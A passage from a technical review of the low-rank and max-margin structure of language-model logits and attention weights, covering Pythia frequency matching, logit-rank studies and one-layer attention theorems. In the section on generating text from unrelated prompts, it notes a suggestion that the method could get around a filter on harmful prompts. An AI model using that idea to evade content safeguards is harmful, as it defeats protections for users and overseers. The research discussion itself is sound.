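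The centred support table is an exact solution to this problem. Each context's column has 1 − 1/V in the row of its next word and −1/V in every other row. If all words follow equally many contexts, the table has V − 1 equal singular values, so with a vocabulary of 50,000, it takes about 45,000 components to reach 90% of the squared size. Real word counts are uneven, which lowers this number. The squared singular values are then close to the numbers of contexts that the individual words follow. Under Zipf's law, where the r-th most common word occurs 1/r times as often as the most common one, reaching 90% still takes about 16,000 components, so the growing part is far from low-rank.

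### Grouping similar contexts

Training also includes short contexts, because the model predicts the next token after every prefix of a passage, and short prefixes recur with many different next tokens. Zhao and Thrampoulidis argue that these overlapping contexts give the support table its rich patterns. But each distinct context has only one column in the table, however often it occurs, so columns for unique long contexts far outnumber those for repeated short ones. The free-vector model also has no link between a long context and its opening words, apart from the word vectors that all contexts share.

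A real network has such links, and it may give nearly the same vector to contexts that differ only in distant or unimportant words. Training would then act on those contexts as a group, and the group's support set would contain every word that follows any of them.

Izzo found some evidence of this kind of pooling. Pythia's training loss depends only on strings that begin at the start of a window, so a model that minimised it exactly would match next-word counts from those positions alone. The models' predictions were closer to counts from the whole corpus, partly because those counts include about 2,049 times as many positions and so are less noisy. But counts of strings that begin one token or 1,024 tokens into a window, which are as noisy as counts from the start of the window, fitted the predictions about as well. When a model is given a string on its own, its prediction therefore reflects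 occurrences that had other text before them.

The pooling disappeared when Izzo trained a model for 1,000 steps on only two batches of text. The model matched the strings that began at the start of a window, but a one-token offset made the match much worse. Two batches contain little to pool, so this is not a clean comparison, but it suggests that a model may stop grouping similar contexts as its loss approaches the entropy floor, where the theorem applies.

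It is also unclear how broad the groups should be. If each context is its own group, the finite part vanishes. If the groups are very broad and the corpus is large, almost any word will follow some member of a group. A group whose support set is the whole vocabulary has a column of zeros in L_mm, and its column in L_in is no longer sparse because it holds a log frequency for every word. The split is informative only for groupings between these extremes, and the theorem provides no rule for choosing one.

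### How far trained models are from the entropy floor

Izzo measured how closely Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters match the next-word frequencies in their training corpus. Almost all contexts in a random sample would have been unique, so he grouped contexts by length, from 1 to 64 tokens, and by number of occurrences. He then drew the same number from each group where enough were available, which gave 83,963 contexts. He compared each model's probabilities with the corpus frequencies using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

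The distance was at most 0.0056, an almost perfect match, for 20% of the sampled contexts, but it was close to 1 for many others. The table gives medians for the 12-billion-parameter model, with entropy in nats.

| | Closest tenth | Whole sample | Farthest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences in the corpus | 22,009 | 3,573 | 2 |
| Length in tokens | 32 | 8 | 8 |
| Entropy of the corpus frequencies | 0.003 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
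| Entropy of the model's prediction | 0.0007 | 2.51 | 4.52 |

The closest matches are mostly templates, markup and code with one fixed continuation. The worst are mostly contexts that occur once or twice. For example, "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once, so its next word has a relative frequency of 1 in the corpus. The model's prediction has an entropy of 6.15 nats, equivalent to an even choice among about 470 tokens. That is sensible, but a model at the entropy floor would have to give the observed word a probability of 1. Such contexts make up a small part of Izzo's sample but a much larger part of the corpus.

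The models also did poorly on some very common contexts. Among contexts with at least 10,000 occurrences, the distance rose with the entropy of the corpus frequencies (rank correlation 0.81 for the largest model). A fragment of Java code ending in "private String" occurs 14,151 times with many different continuations, and its distance was 0.79. L_in should contain the most information for these very common contexts, yet the model did not reproduce their frequencies. It did better on longer contexts in this group.

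Chance differences between training runs do not explain the gap. Izzo compared models with the same design but different random starting weights and data order. For the larger models, two runs differed less from each other than either did from the corpus frequencies. The results for the 12-billion-parameter model need some caution because its developers set its initial weights incorrectly.

### Sorted logits show no obvious gap

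Near the entropy floor, the next-token logits for one context should show a wide gap between the words in its support set and all the others. If the support set is a single word, the sorted logits should drop steeply after the first one and then level off.

In *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri sorted the logits of ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Qwen families on passages from ten books. The r-th largest logit followed the formula

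z_(r) ≈ μ − α log r

over the top 2,000 tokens, with an average R² of about 0.99. The slope α was between 1.4 and 1.7. At a slope of 1.5, the logit falls by about 1 from the first token to the second and by about 11 from the first to the 2,000th, with no steep drop in between. This is what we would expect from models that are still far from the theorem's limit. The test is indirect, however, because the theorem covers only contexts in the training data, and the books may not have been part of it.

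Sorted samples from a Gaussian distribution also gave an R² of about 0.99, and exponential samples gave 0.97, so the straight-line shape is not specific to language. The slope, however, changes with training. In Pythia it started at about 0.2, which makes the top token only 4.6 times as probable as the 2,000th. At a slope of 1.5 the ratio is about 89,000. Most of the change in the curves came early, and the final pattern was clearly visible by step 512 of 143,000. Why training leads to slopes in this range is an open question. Sorting discards which token has which logit, so these curves contain no information about matrix rank.

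### Models are narrower than their vocabularies

The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model has 2,560 dimensions for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, far fewer than the theorem requires.

A narrow model can still approach the entropy floor if every context has a single next word. Two dimensions are enough if the word vectors are equally spaced around a circle and each context vector points at its next word. That word then has the highest logit, and lengthening the vectors brings its probability as close to 1 as we like. But the vectors must be very long. With 50,000 words, the cosine between neighbouring word vectors is less than 1 by about eight parts in a billion, so a logit gap of 1 requires the product of the word and context vectors' lengths to be about 127 million. Limiting the width therefore changes which solution is smallest, and the theorem does not describe the new smallest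 solution.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis conjecture that a model with d dimensions learns the d largest singular directions of the centred support table. In the Zipf example above, the 2,560 largest directions would account for about 74% of the table's squared size. The conjecture held in a small experiment that used free vectors and squared error instead of cross-entropy loss. This is weak support, because the best low-rank approximation under squared error always keeps the largest components.

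Izzo tested whether width explains the gap between the models and the corpus frequencies. He replaced the network with a table of logits constrained only to have rank at most 2,560, and fitted it directly to the frequencies for his 83,963 contexts. The table fitted far more closely than any trained Pythia model, including those wider than 2,560 dimensions, so a better low-rank solution exists for this sample than the ones the transformers learned. This counts against a suggestion by Yang and colleagues in 2018 that natural language needs logits of higher rank than models can produce.

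The comparison favours the free table because it had to fit only about 84,000 contexts, while training involved about 300 billion predictions. Izzo notes that his contexts account for 254 billion occurrences in the corpus, but leaves open whether the result would hold for a larger sample. The good fit also does not show that L_mm has low rank, because low-rank logits can produce nearly the right probabilities even when L_mm has the highest possible rank, as in the circle example.

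### Logits over many continuations

The strongest evidence for low rank in large models comes from a different table of next-token logits. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty built a table with a row for each history h, such as a prompt, and a column for each pair of a future f and a candidate token z. Each entry is the logit of z after h followed by f, minus the mean logit over the vocabulary. With enough futures, a row contains all the information needed to generate text after its history.

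The width of the model does not limit the rank of this table of histories and futures. Suppose a model of width 1 has logits after history h and future f equal to a number c(h,f) times a fixed nonzero vector. With four histories and four futures, suppose c(h,f) is 1 when the history and future have the same index and 0 otherwise. Any table of single-token logits from this model has rank at most 1, but the table of histories and futures has rank 4, and its rank can grow with every history and future added. Low rank would mean that a few numbers summarise how a history affects all later predictions.

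Golowich, Liu and Shetty took up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia text and kept the 50 most likely tokens for each future. The singular values roughly followed a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^(−α). The last column of the table below gives the effective rank at 90% for each exponent α, assuming 10,000 rows and a power law that holds for every singular value. These figures are rough because the fit leaves out the largest singular value.

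| Model | Exponent α | Implied effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7b | 0.536 | 2,600 |
| OLMo-1b | 0.561 | 1,800 |
| Mamba-1.4b | 0.563 | 1,800 |
| Gemma-1b | 0.565 | 1,700 |
| Llama-1b | 0.573 | 1,500 |
| OLMo-1b before training | 0.374 | 6,800 |

An exponent of 1/2 is the threshold because the squared singular values are proportional to i^(−2α), and their sum stays finite only if 2α is greater than 1. Above the threshold, a fixed number of components reaches 90% however large the table becomes, while below it the number needed grows in proportion to the table's size. All the trained models are above the threshold and the untrained one is below it.

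However, the fixed number can be very large, and for Llama-1b's exponent it is about four million. The exponents also fell slightly as the tables grew, and a small further fall would take some below 1/2. "Low-rank" in this work describes how the error changes with table size, and does not mean that a few components are enough.

The researchers also followed OLMo-1b through training, using a fixed set of about 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures. They measured the error of a low-rank approximation as the average KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal. The error dropped sharply early in training and then rose slowly towards its final value. If a growing low-rank part came to dominate the logits, we would expect the error relative to the size of the logits to keep falling. But KL divergence also depends on the size of the logits, so the slow rise alone does not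 rule out such a part coming to dominate.

These results show that approximate low rank emerges during training, but they do not confirm the theorem's mechanism. Golowich, Liu and Shetty did not compare the logits with a support table or separate a finite part from a growing part. Their logit table also covers sequences of tokens, while the theorem concerns single next tokens. The results are also not direct evidence about attention logits, since Mamba, a state-space model that does not use attention, shows the same pattern.

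### Generating text from unrelated prompts

In a low-rank table, some rows are close to linear combinations of others. Golowich, Liu and Shetty used this to continue a prompt by querying the model only on other texts. They found coefficients that express the target prompt's row as a linear combination of the rows of 40,000 other histories. To generate each token, they appended the text generated so far to every history, combined the resulting logits with the same coefficients, and sampled from the softmax.

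The test used OLMo-1b with 50 target prompts and continuations of 15 tokens. A harder version shuffled the tokens among all the histories and among all the futures, so that the model was given only nonsense. The table gives the total KL divergence from the model's own predictions over the 15 tokens.

| Method | Wikipedia histories | Shuffled histories |
|---|---|---|
| Linear combination | 2.85 | 4.95 |
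| Linear combination, fitted to the first token only | 10.79 | 14.41 |
| OLMo-1b limited to the last 5 tokens | 17.77 | 17.56 |
| An earlier checkpoint of OLMo-1b | 6.46 | 6.55 |

The combination fitted only to the first token did well at the start and then went wrong, so the longer futures contain information that single-token logits lack. The experiment still depends on the target prompt, because finding the coefficients requires the model's logits for that prompt followed by each future. Golowich, Liu and Shetty suggest that a different model could supply the coefficients, which might let someone get around a filter on harmful prompts. In a separate test, the main directions of the table overlapped substantially between different trained models, so the relationships between histories come partly from the text. We would expect this overlap from the theorem, but also from any account in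 which models learn the same language.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) prove in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that an efficient algorithm can learn any model with approximately low logit rank by querying its logits. The theorem requires the approximation error to fall as a high inverse power of the rank, but the error they measured for OLMo2-1b falls roughly as the rank to the power −0.1. At that rate, halving the error requires about 1,000 times the rank. A simplified version of the algorithm, applied to a small model trained on children's stories, produced readable but clumsy sentences at rank 4,000.

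### The order in which training finds singular directions

Zhao and Thrampoulidis offer a possible explanation of how low-rank structure develops. They call each singular direction of the centred support table a concept. A concept assigns a positive or negative number to every word and every context. Their proof that training learns the strongest directions first covers only squared error. If training starts from small vectors of scale exp(−δ), aligned with the singular directions, direction k reaches a share

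a_k(t) = 1 / (1 + (σ_k·exp(2δ) − 1)·exp(−2σ_k t))

of its final strength at time t. The share stays near zero until t is about δ/σ_k and then rises quickly to 1. A direction with a singular value of 10 therefore appears about five times earlier than one with a singular value of 2.

Small experiments with trained networks are consistent with this order. A two-layer transformer trained on template sentences about organisms had separated animals from plants by epoch 20, and learned finer categories such as "lives in water" between epochs 40 and 200. The same order could explain OLMo-1b's error curve if a few large directions dominate early in training and many smaller ones are added later, but neither group of researchers tested this.

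The order can follow frequency rather than meaning. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also consider one-label data in which half the classes are more common than the other half. The largest singular values then belong to distinctions among the common classes, and the smallest to distinctions among the rare ones. An image classifier trained on two common and two rare classes learned the distinctions in this order. If every long context has a single next word, the leading directions should separate the most frequent words from one another, whatever those words mean.

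Semantic categories need overlapping support sets, and the study's datasets have them. Zhao and Thrampoulidis used frequent contexts of two to six tokens from TinyStories and from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Each dataset had 10,000 contexts and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Single directions mostly had no clear meaning. When the researchers grouped words by their signs on the top five to seven directions, some groups were recognisable, such as past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. They judged the groups by looking at the 40 most typical words in each, without a numerical score.

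They also found recognisable groups in GPT-2. The support table for GPT-2's training text was too large to compute, so they used the singular vectors of the model's unembedding matrix instead. This shows that GPT-2's word vectors contain semantic groups, but it does not test whether those groups come from the support table.

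## A matching split in the logits of one attention layer

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, prove that attention logits can split in much the same way as next-token logits. They train a single attention layer to predict the next token and show that its key-query weights approach the form

W ≈ C·W_svm + W_fin

As C grows without limit, C·W_svm drives the attention on low-priority tokens towards zero, and the finite part W_fin divides the attention among the tokens that remain. The proof depends on the layer being much simpler than one in a real transformer.

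### A layer that predicts by copying

The layer uses the last token of a text as its only query. If the text ends in token k, the attention logit for token i is

e_i·W e_k

where e_i is the embedding of token i. W is the transpose of the key-query matrix M, with the division by √d_h folded in. Gradient descent changes W directly instead of changing W_Q and W_K. The embeddings contain no information about position, so two copies of a word get the same logit.

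The value matrix is the identity, so the layer outputs the average of the embeddings in the text, weighted by the attention weights. A fixed output head scores each word y by the dot product of this average with a vector c_y. Li and colleagues assume that c_y·e_y = 1 and that c_y·e_i = 0 for every other token i. The score of y then equals the total attention weight on the copies of y in the text. They treat this score as the predicted probability of y, without a second softmax, and minimise

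L(W) = −(1/n) Σ log(total attention weight on the next word)

where the sum runs over the n training texts.

Attention logits normally have no labels. This layer can predict a word only by attending to a copy of it, so the next word serves as a label for its logits.

### Token-priority graphs

Li and colleagues group the training texts by their last token and build a graph of tokens for each group, which they call a token-priority graph. For every text that ends in the token k, they draw an arrow in k's graph from the next token to each of the other tokens in the text. An arrow from a to b therefore means that some text ending in k contained both tokens and continued with a.

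For example, suppose two texts end in k. One contains a, b and k and continues with a, while the other contains b, d and k and continues with b. The first text gives arrows from a to b and k, and the second gives arrows from b to d and k. No route leads back from b to a, so a has strict priority over b. Similarly, b has strict priority over d and k.

If another text contained a and b but continued with b, an arrow would also run from b to a, and neither token would have priority over the other. A strongly connected component is a maximal group of tokens in which every token can be reached from every other by following arrows. All tokens in a component have equal priority.

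Tokens can end up in the same component even if every text has only one continuation. Suppose that three texts end in k:

- one contains a and b and continues with a
- one contains b and d and continues with b
- one contains d and a and continues with d

Each token's logit depends only on that token and k, not on the rest of the text. The arrows form a circle, and no set of logits can rank a above b, b above d and d above a. The loss is lowest when a, b and d have equal logits, which splits the attention evenly in each text and leaves a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. In the free-vector model of Zhao and colleagues, the loss could approach zero because the three texts would be different contexts with separate logits.

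### Why one part grows and the other settles

W_svm is the matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) that satisfies two conditions for every last token k:

(e_i − e_j)·W_svm e_k = 0 for i and j in the same component

(e_i − e_j)·W_svm e_k ≥ 1 for every arrow from i to j with no route back

These conditions resemble those on L_mm in the next-token theorem, with components in place of support sets. If the embeddings are orthonormal (perpendicular and of length 1), W_svm in the two-text example gives a logit of 1.25 to a, 0.25 to b, and −0.75 to each of d and k.

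The logit for a exceeds the logit for d by 2, although no training text contained both. In a new text with a and d but not b, the layer would therefore attend to a. *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for a similar one-layer model. The attention weight on the right token approaches 1 if chains of training examples rank it above every other token in an unseen text.

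The finite part W_fin is a linear combination of the matrices (e_i − e_j)e_kᵀ, where i and j belong to the same component in the graph for k. With orthonormal embeddings, it can only shift logits between tokens of equal priority. It minimises the loss that remains once the growing part has removed all attention from lower-priority tokens.

The theorem covers gradient descent with a sufficiently small constant step size from any starting point. The size of W grows without limit, its direction converges to that of W_svm, and its projection onto the space of within-component differences converges to W_fin. If no token has strict priority over another, W_svm is zero and W has no growing part.

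With orthonormal embeddings, a gradient step on a training text raises the logit of its next word in proportion to 1 minus that word's attention weight, and lowers the logit of every other token in proportion to that token's attention weight. These weights never reach zero, so the steps keep lowering the logits of low-priority tokens, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Li and colleagues prove that the gradient step always has a positive component along W_svm, however large W already is, so no finite W minimises the loss.

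Within a component, loops in the graph stop the gaps between logits from growing indefinitely. Suppose the logit of a kept rising above that of b. The arrows lead from b back to a, so for some text along that path, the next word would lose nearly all its attention weight and the loss would grow without limit.

The loss on each text is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials minus a linear term. This is convex in W, so there are no poor local minima, although softmax usually makes the loss of an attention layer non-convex.

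### The same numbers as in the next-token example

Suppose that every text contains a, b and c once each and ends in c. The next word is a in three quarters of the texts and b in the rest. Arrows run both ways between a and b, and from each of them to c, so a and b form one component with priority over c. With orthonormal embeddings, the attention logits for a, b and c are

C·(1/3, 1/3, −2/3) + (0.549, −0.549, 0)

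These are the numbers from the first context in the three-word example of next-token logits. With the finite part alone (C = 0), c receives 30% of the attention. Its share falls to 5.5% at C = 2 and 0.3% at C = 5, while a always receives three times as much attention as b.

The numbers agree because both calculations use softmax to convert three logits into probabilities and a log loss to compare those probabilities with the frequencies 3/4, 1/4 and 0. This combination produces the split whether the softmax is in an attention layer or at the output. The match is not evidence that attention logits have the same structure as next-token logits in an ordinary transformer, which computes the two separately.

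Small changes to the example break the match. If every text contained a twice, the two copies would share the attention on a, and the gap between the logits of a and b would fall from log 3 (1.10) to log 1.5 (0.41). Adding an output softmax, which ordinary language models apply to their next-token logits, also breaks the match. If the model multiplied the head's three scores by 5 and then applied a softmax, the loss would be lowest with about 61% of the attention on a and 39% on b, instead of 75% and 25%. The layer would still ignore c, but the finite part would no longer equal the log-odds of the next words.

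### Experiments on random data

Li and colleagues tested the theorem on very small random datasets, averaging the results of each experiment over 100 datasets. They divided each gradient by its length so that W would grow faster. The correlation in the table measures how closely the direction of W matches that of W_svm, where 1 is an exact match.

| | General data | Data without loops | Large vocabulary |
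|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 6 | 8 | 10,000 |
| Embedding dimension | 8 | 8 | 128 |
| Texts | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Tokens per text | 4 | 6 | 64 |
| Correlation with W_svm | 0.987 | above 0.99 | 0.987 |
| Distance from W_fin | below 0.01 | no finite part | 0.025 |

The runs with small vocabularies took 4,000 steps. The results agree with the theorem, but the data met or nearly met its assumptions, and none of the texts came from natural language.

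### Other output heads and losses

The proof of convexity requires the output head to align exactly with the embeddings. Li and colleagues describe this as a variant of weight tying, the common practice of using one matrix for both. But weight tying alone does not make c_y·e_i zero for every other token.

They also trained layers under a looser condition, which only requires each c_y to score its own word's embedding highest. Attending to a wrong word can then still give part of the score, and the loss may not be convex. With either squared or cross-entropy loss, gradient descent often ended at a local solution instead of W_svm.

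To describe these local solutions, Li and colleagues rebuilt the graphs with arrows that start from the tokens the trained layer attended to, instead of from the correct next words. The max-margin solution for the new graphs had a correlation above 0.99 with the trained weights. For the cross-entropy loss, the finite part was about 0.09 from the one computed with the new graphs and 9.59 from the one computed with the original graphs. Because building the new graphs requires the trained weights, this method does not predict which local solution training will reach.

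If the graphs have no loops, a weaker theorem holds under the looser condition on the head. It covers the regularisation path (the best W of each permitted size, as that size grows) but not gradient descent.

### A vocabulary no larger than the embedding dimension

The alignment condition also requires linearly independent embeddings, so the vocabulary cannot be larger than the embedding dimension. The next-token theorem has a similar condition, and large language models are far from meeting either.

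The experiment with 10,000 words and 128 dimensions suggests the result can hold more widely. Li and colleagues read the attention weight on each word directly instead of using the output head. But the experiment's 16 texts of 64 tokens can contain at most 1,024 of the 10,000 words, and each text had fewer tokens than there were dimensions, which makes the right token easier to separate from the others.

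Another experiment used 16 texts of 128 tokens, a vocabulary of 512, and dimensions from 2 to 512. When the dimension was small, no W could satisfy all the conditions on W_svm. In those cases, training separated the tokens in a subset of the texts, and a relaxed problem with the conditions from that subset described the result.

### Predictions that are not copies

The theorem requires the next word to appear in the text, so it covers only predictions that copy a word from the text. In the earlier example "Lily wants to try the", none of the continuations "soup", "game" and "movie" appears in the text. Under the alignment condition, such a text has no effect on W, because the score of its next word is zero wherever the layer attends.

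Wu and colleagues relax this condition and replace the identity value matrix with a trained one. They first train the combined value and output matrix on one-token texts to map each token to a fixed successor. They then freeze this matrix and train only the combined key-query matrix. A text now has to contain the token whose successor is the next word, instead of the next word itself. The model also has an ordinary output softmax. The attention logits still have a growing part with a max-margin direction, so that finding does not depend on literal copying.

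Their assumptions rule out a finite part because they require every text to have one correct token that a single matrix can rank above all the others. They also require the correct token to occur in the text at least as often as any other token.

Freezing the value side matters because, when trained, it can lower the loss even if the attention logits change little. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, studied a one-layer model in which the key-query and value sides learn at once. The texts contain both tokens that identify the next word and uninformative tokens. In simulations, the training loss approached zero at every ratio of the two learning rates they tried. When the key-query side learned 100 times as fast as the value side, nearly all the attention went to the informative tokens. When it learned 100 times more slowly,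 attention stayed close to uniform, because the value and output weights had learned to predict the next word from an almost even average of the tokens.

### One layer, trained to the limit

In a deeper layer, the input vectors depend on the rest of the text and change during training, so there is no fixed set of tokens to build a graph from. Li and colleagues leave multi-layer models, multi-head models and the effect of feed-forward layers to future work.

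Training approaches the theorem's limit slowly. In the three-word example, C grows roughly as log(0.65·ηt) after t steps of size η. With η = 0.01, C reaches only about 8.8 after a million steps, and each tenfold increase in steps adds about 2.3. The attention weights settle much sooner, since c already receives only 0.3% of the attention at C = 5.

More training data can eliminate the growing part. Suppose one text ends in "the", contains both "cat" and "dog", and continues with "cat", while a similar text continues with "dog". The graph then has arrows in both directions between the two words, so they have equal priority after "the". Li and colleagues found in simulations that adding texts while keeping everything else fixed eventually merges the whole graph into one component. W_svm is then zero, and the attention logits stay finite.

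*Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2025) uses the same model and assumptions to show that combining two datasets can turn a strict priority into a tie but never reverses it, because every directed path in one dataset's graph remains in the combined graph. We therefore expect many ties and few strict priorities for a frequent last token in a large corpus. The growing part is also as sensitive to rare texts as in the next-token theorem.

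### The Frobenius norm does not favour low rank

W_svm has the smallest Frobenius norm, whereas L_mm in the next-token theorem has the smallest nuclear norm. With orthonormal embeddings, the squared Frobenius norm of W_svm is the sum of the squared lengths of the vectors W_svm e_k. Each condition concerns only one last token, so the solution for each last token is independent of the others. Minimizing the Frobenius norm therefore doesn't favor using the same pattern of logits after different last tokens, which would lower the rank of W_svm.

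For example, suppose that one text contains a and ends in p, another contains a and ends in q, and both continue with a. The table gives the logits for a, p and q in that order.

| | Smallest Frobenius norm | Shared pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Logits after p | 1/2, −1/2, 0 | 2/3, −1/3, −1/3 |
| Logits after q | 1/2, 0, −1/2 | 2/3, −1/3, −1/3 |
| Squared Frobenius norm | 1 | 1.33 |
| Nuclear norm | 1.37 | 1.15 |
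| Rank | 2 | 1 |

Both solutions satisfy the conditions. The theorem selects the one with rank 2, although the other has the smallest possible nuclear norm. With 1,000 different last tokens instead of two, the growing part would have rank 1,000 and an effective rank of 800 at 90%. A rank-one matrix that always scores *a* above everything else would also satisfy the conditions.

The theorem puts no limit on the rank of the finite part either. W_fin involves few pairs of tokens if the graphs have few loops, but it can involve many if large components form. The theorem therefore gives a split into a growing part and a finite part, but it does not imply that the growing part is low-rank or that the finite part is sparse.

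The norm also depends on the training algorithm. Wu and colleagues prove that Adam leads to the Frobenius solution in their model, as gradient descent does in Li and colleagues' model. Muon, a recent optimizer that sets all the non-zero singular values of each update to 1, instead maximises the margin relative to the spectral norm (the largest singular value). This norm does not favour low rank either, because the other singular values can grow as large as the largest one without increasing it. Experiments with 64 tokens and 1,024 texts were consistent with this difference after 20,000 steps.

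### No proof yet for separate keys and queries

Real attention heads train W_Q and W_K separately, which can change the norm that training minimises. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (2023) proves that, on the regularisation path, using a combined matrix leads to a solution that minimises the Frobenius norm, while using separate matrices leads to one that minimises the nuclear norm. The paper studies classification, not next-token prediction. It also conjectures that attention weights split into a growing part and a finite part, which Li and colleagues later proved for their setting.

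Vashisht and Ramaswamy analyze separate key and query matrices trained with a next-token loss. If the two matrices start balanced, their product follows the same gradient as a single combined matrix, but each step is rescaled according to the product's current singular values. The paper does not determine the direction in which the product grows and has no theorem about a finite part.

| | Key-query weights | Training task | Norm of the growing part | Finite part |
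|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | combined | next token | Frobenius | proved |
| *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* | combined or separate | classification | Frobenius or nuclear | conjectured |
| Wu and colleagues | combined | next token | spectral or Frobenius | excluded by the assumptions |
| Vashisht and Ramaswamy | combined or separate | next token | not determined | not studied |

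Other work on the max-margin view of attention has similar limits. *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention* (2024), for example, also uses a combined key-query matrix. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) cites eight papers that connect attention to max-margin problems, and it credits Li and colleagues with analyzing next-token prediction in a single layer. A literature search found no proof that combines separately trained keys and queries, a next-token loss and a finite part.

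## What raises or lowers the rank of the key-query matrix

Each attention head has two separate matrices, W_Q and W_K. Training them separately by gradient descent favours a key-query matrix M of lower rank than training M directly would. Weight decay strengthens this effect, and the Muon optimizer counteracts it. Lowering the rank of M also lowers the maximum rank of the attention logits, because the logit table Z is M multiplied on both sides by the token vectors.

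### Why separate matrices change the norm

The regularisation path consists of the best weights within a size limit R as R grows. If training updates M directly, R limits the Frobenius norm of M. If it updates W_Q and W_K instead, R limits ½(‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²). The smallest value of this expression for a given product M is the nuclear norm of M, so M can be any matrix with rank at most d_h and nuclear norm at most R.

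Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues apply this argument in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* to one attention layer that sorts texts into two classes. A fixed vector v converts the layer's output into a class score. In a text with label Y = ±1, each token x_t has the value Y·(v·x_t), and the best token to attend to is the one with the highest value. As R grows, the direction of M approaches that of the smallest matrix that gives the best token in every text a logit at least 1 higher than any other token's. "Smallest" means lowest Frobenius norm if training updates M directly, and lowest nuclear norm if it updates W_Q and W_K.

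The data must be separable, meaning that some M satisfies all these conditions at once. Almost every dataset is separable if d_model is at least as large as both the number of training texts and one less than the number of tokens per text. A language corpus has far more texts than d_model, so this guarantee does not cover it.

The nuclear-norm result holds only on the regularisation path. With separate key and query matrices the problem is not convex, so gradient descent could converge to another solution. In Tarzanagh and colleagues' experiments, gradient descent moved towards the nuclear-norm solution.

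They also prove that the solution has rank at most the number of training texts, whichever norm applies, because only M's effect on the queries in the data matters. A low rank in an experiment with few texts is therefore not evidence that the nuclear norm applies. With a large corpus, the bound is far above d_h, so it has no effect.

A single entry shows how gradient steps produce the bias towards low rank. Let m = q·k be a product of two numbers, and let g be the negative gradient of the loss with respect to m, with g > 0. If m is trained directly, it grows at rate g. If q and k are trained instead, q grows at rate k·g and k at rate q·g, so m grows at rate (q² + k²)·g. This rate is 2g when q = k = 1 and 0.02g when q = k = 0.1. The same gradient therefore moves an entry of 1 a hundred times as fast as an entry of 0.01, so patterns that are already strong grow faster than weak ones.

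### A pair never seen in training

Suppose each text contains one content token, a or b, and a filler token whose vector is zero, so the filler's logit is always 0. A separate query vector, either query 1 or query 2, determines how the layer divides its attention. The training texts pair query 1 with a, query 1 with b, and query 2 with a. In each of them the content token is the best one, and its score must be at least 1. This constrains three of the four scores in a two-by-two matrix and leaves the score for query 2 with b unconstrained.

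| | Smallest Frobenius norm | Smallest nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| Query 1 with a and b | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Query 2 with a and b | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Squared Frobenius norm | 3 | 4 |
| Singular values | 1.618 and 0.618 | 2 and 0 |
| Nuclear norm | 2.236 | 2 |
| Rank | 2 | 1 |

If a 2 × 2 matrix has three entries equal to 1 and a fourth equal to x, its Frobenius norm is smallest at x = 0, because that norm depends only on the size of each entry. The nuclear norm also depends on how the entries relate to each other. Its square is 3 + x² + 2|1 − x|, which is 5 at x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 4 at x = 1, where the two rows are the same.

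The two solutions differ on a new text that pairs query 2 with b. Under the Frobenius solution, b and the filler both have a logit of 0, so each gets half the attention however large the weights become. Under the nuclear solution, b gets 99.3% of the attention once the weights are five times the size in the table. Because both queries attend to a, this low-rank solution treats them alike for b as well. That helps if the two queries have the same role, but if query 2 should ignore b, the solution wrongly gives b nearly all the attention.

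### A proof for gradient flow

Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, study how separate key and query matrices change during training under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The model again sorts texts into two classes with a fixed output vector, and it is trained with the exponential loss.

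Their first theorem restricts W_Q and W_K to diagonal matrices. M is then diagonal too, and its nuclear norm is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Minimising that sum tends to leave many entries at zero, which lowers the rank. The theorem has several further conditions:

- The data are separable, with one best token per text, and all the other tokens in a text have equal value.
- The head is at least as wide as the token vectors (d_h ≥ d_model).
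- The product of W_Q and W_K starts at zero, but no diagonal position is zero in both matrices.
- The initial loss is below a threshold. A zero product meets this condition if the best tokens are sufficiently more valuable than the rest.
- M divided by its margin approaches a limit, which Sheen and colleagues assume without proof.

Under these conditions, the limit is the diagonal matrix with the smallest nuclear norm that separates the best tokens from the others.

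The second theorem allows full matrices but places strong conditions on the data. The best tokens of different texts must be orthogonal, and each query must be parallel to the best token of its own text. The remaining tokens must come in pairs whose sideways components cancel. The weights must also start with singular directions that match those of the data. Gradient flow then changes only the singular values, so the problem reduces to the diagonal one in rotated coordinates.

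The second theorem therefore does not explain how training finds the right directions. Its width condition also excludes ordinary heads, which are much narrower than the token vectors. Both theorems assume that each text has a single best token, so neither covers next-token prediction in which the same context has several continuations.

### Weight decay acts throughout training

In these proofs, the nuclear norm determines the direction of M as the weights grow without limit. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can affect the rank much earlier. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) analyses a loss that depends on W_Q and W_K only through their product, plus the penalty (λ/2)(‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²).

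Let D = W_Q W_Qᵀ − W_K W_Kᵀ measure the imbalance between the two matrices. The gradient of the original loss changes both terms of D by the same amount, so only the penalty changes D. Under gradient flow,

dD/dt = −2λD

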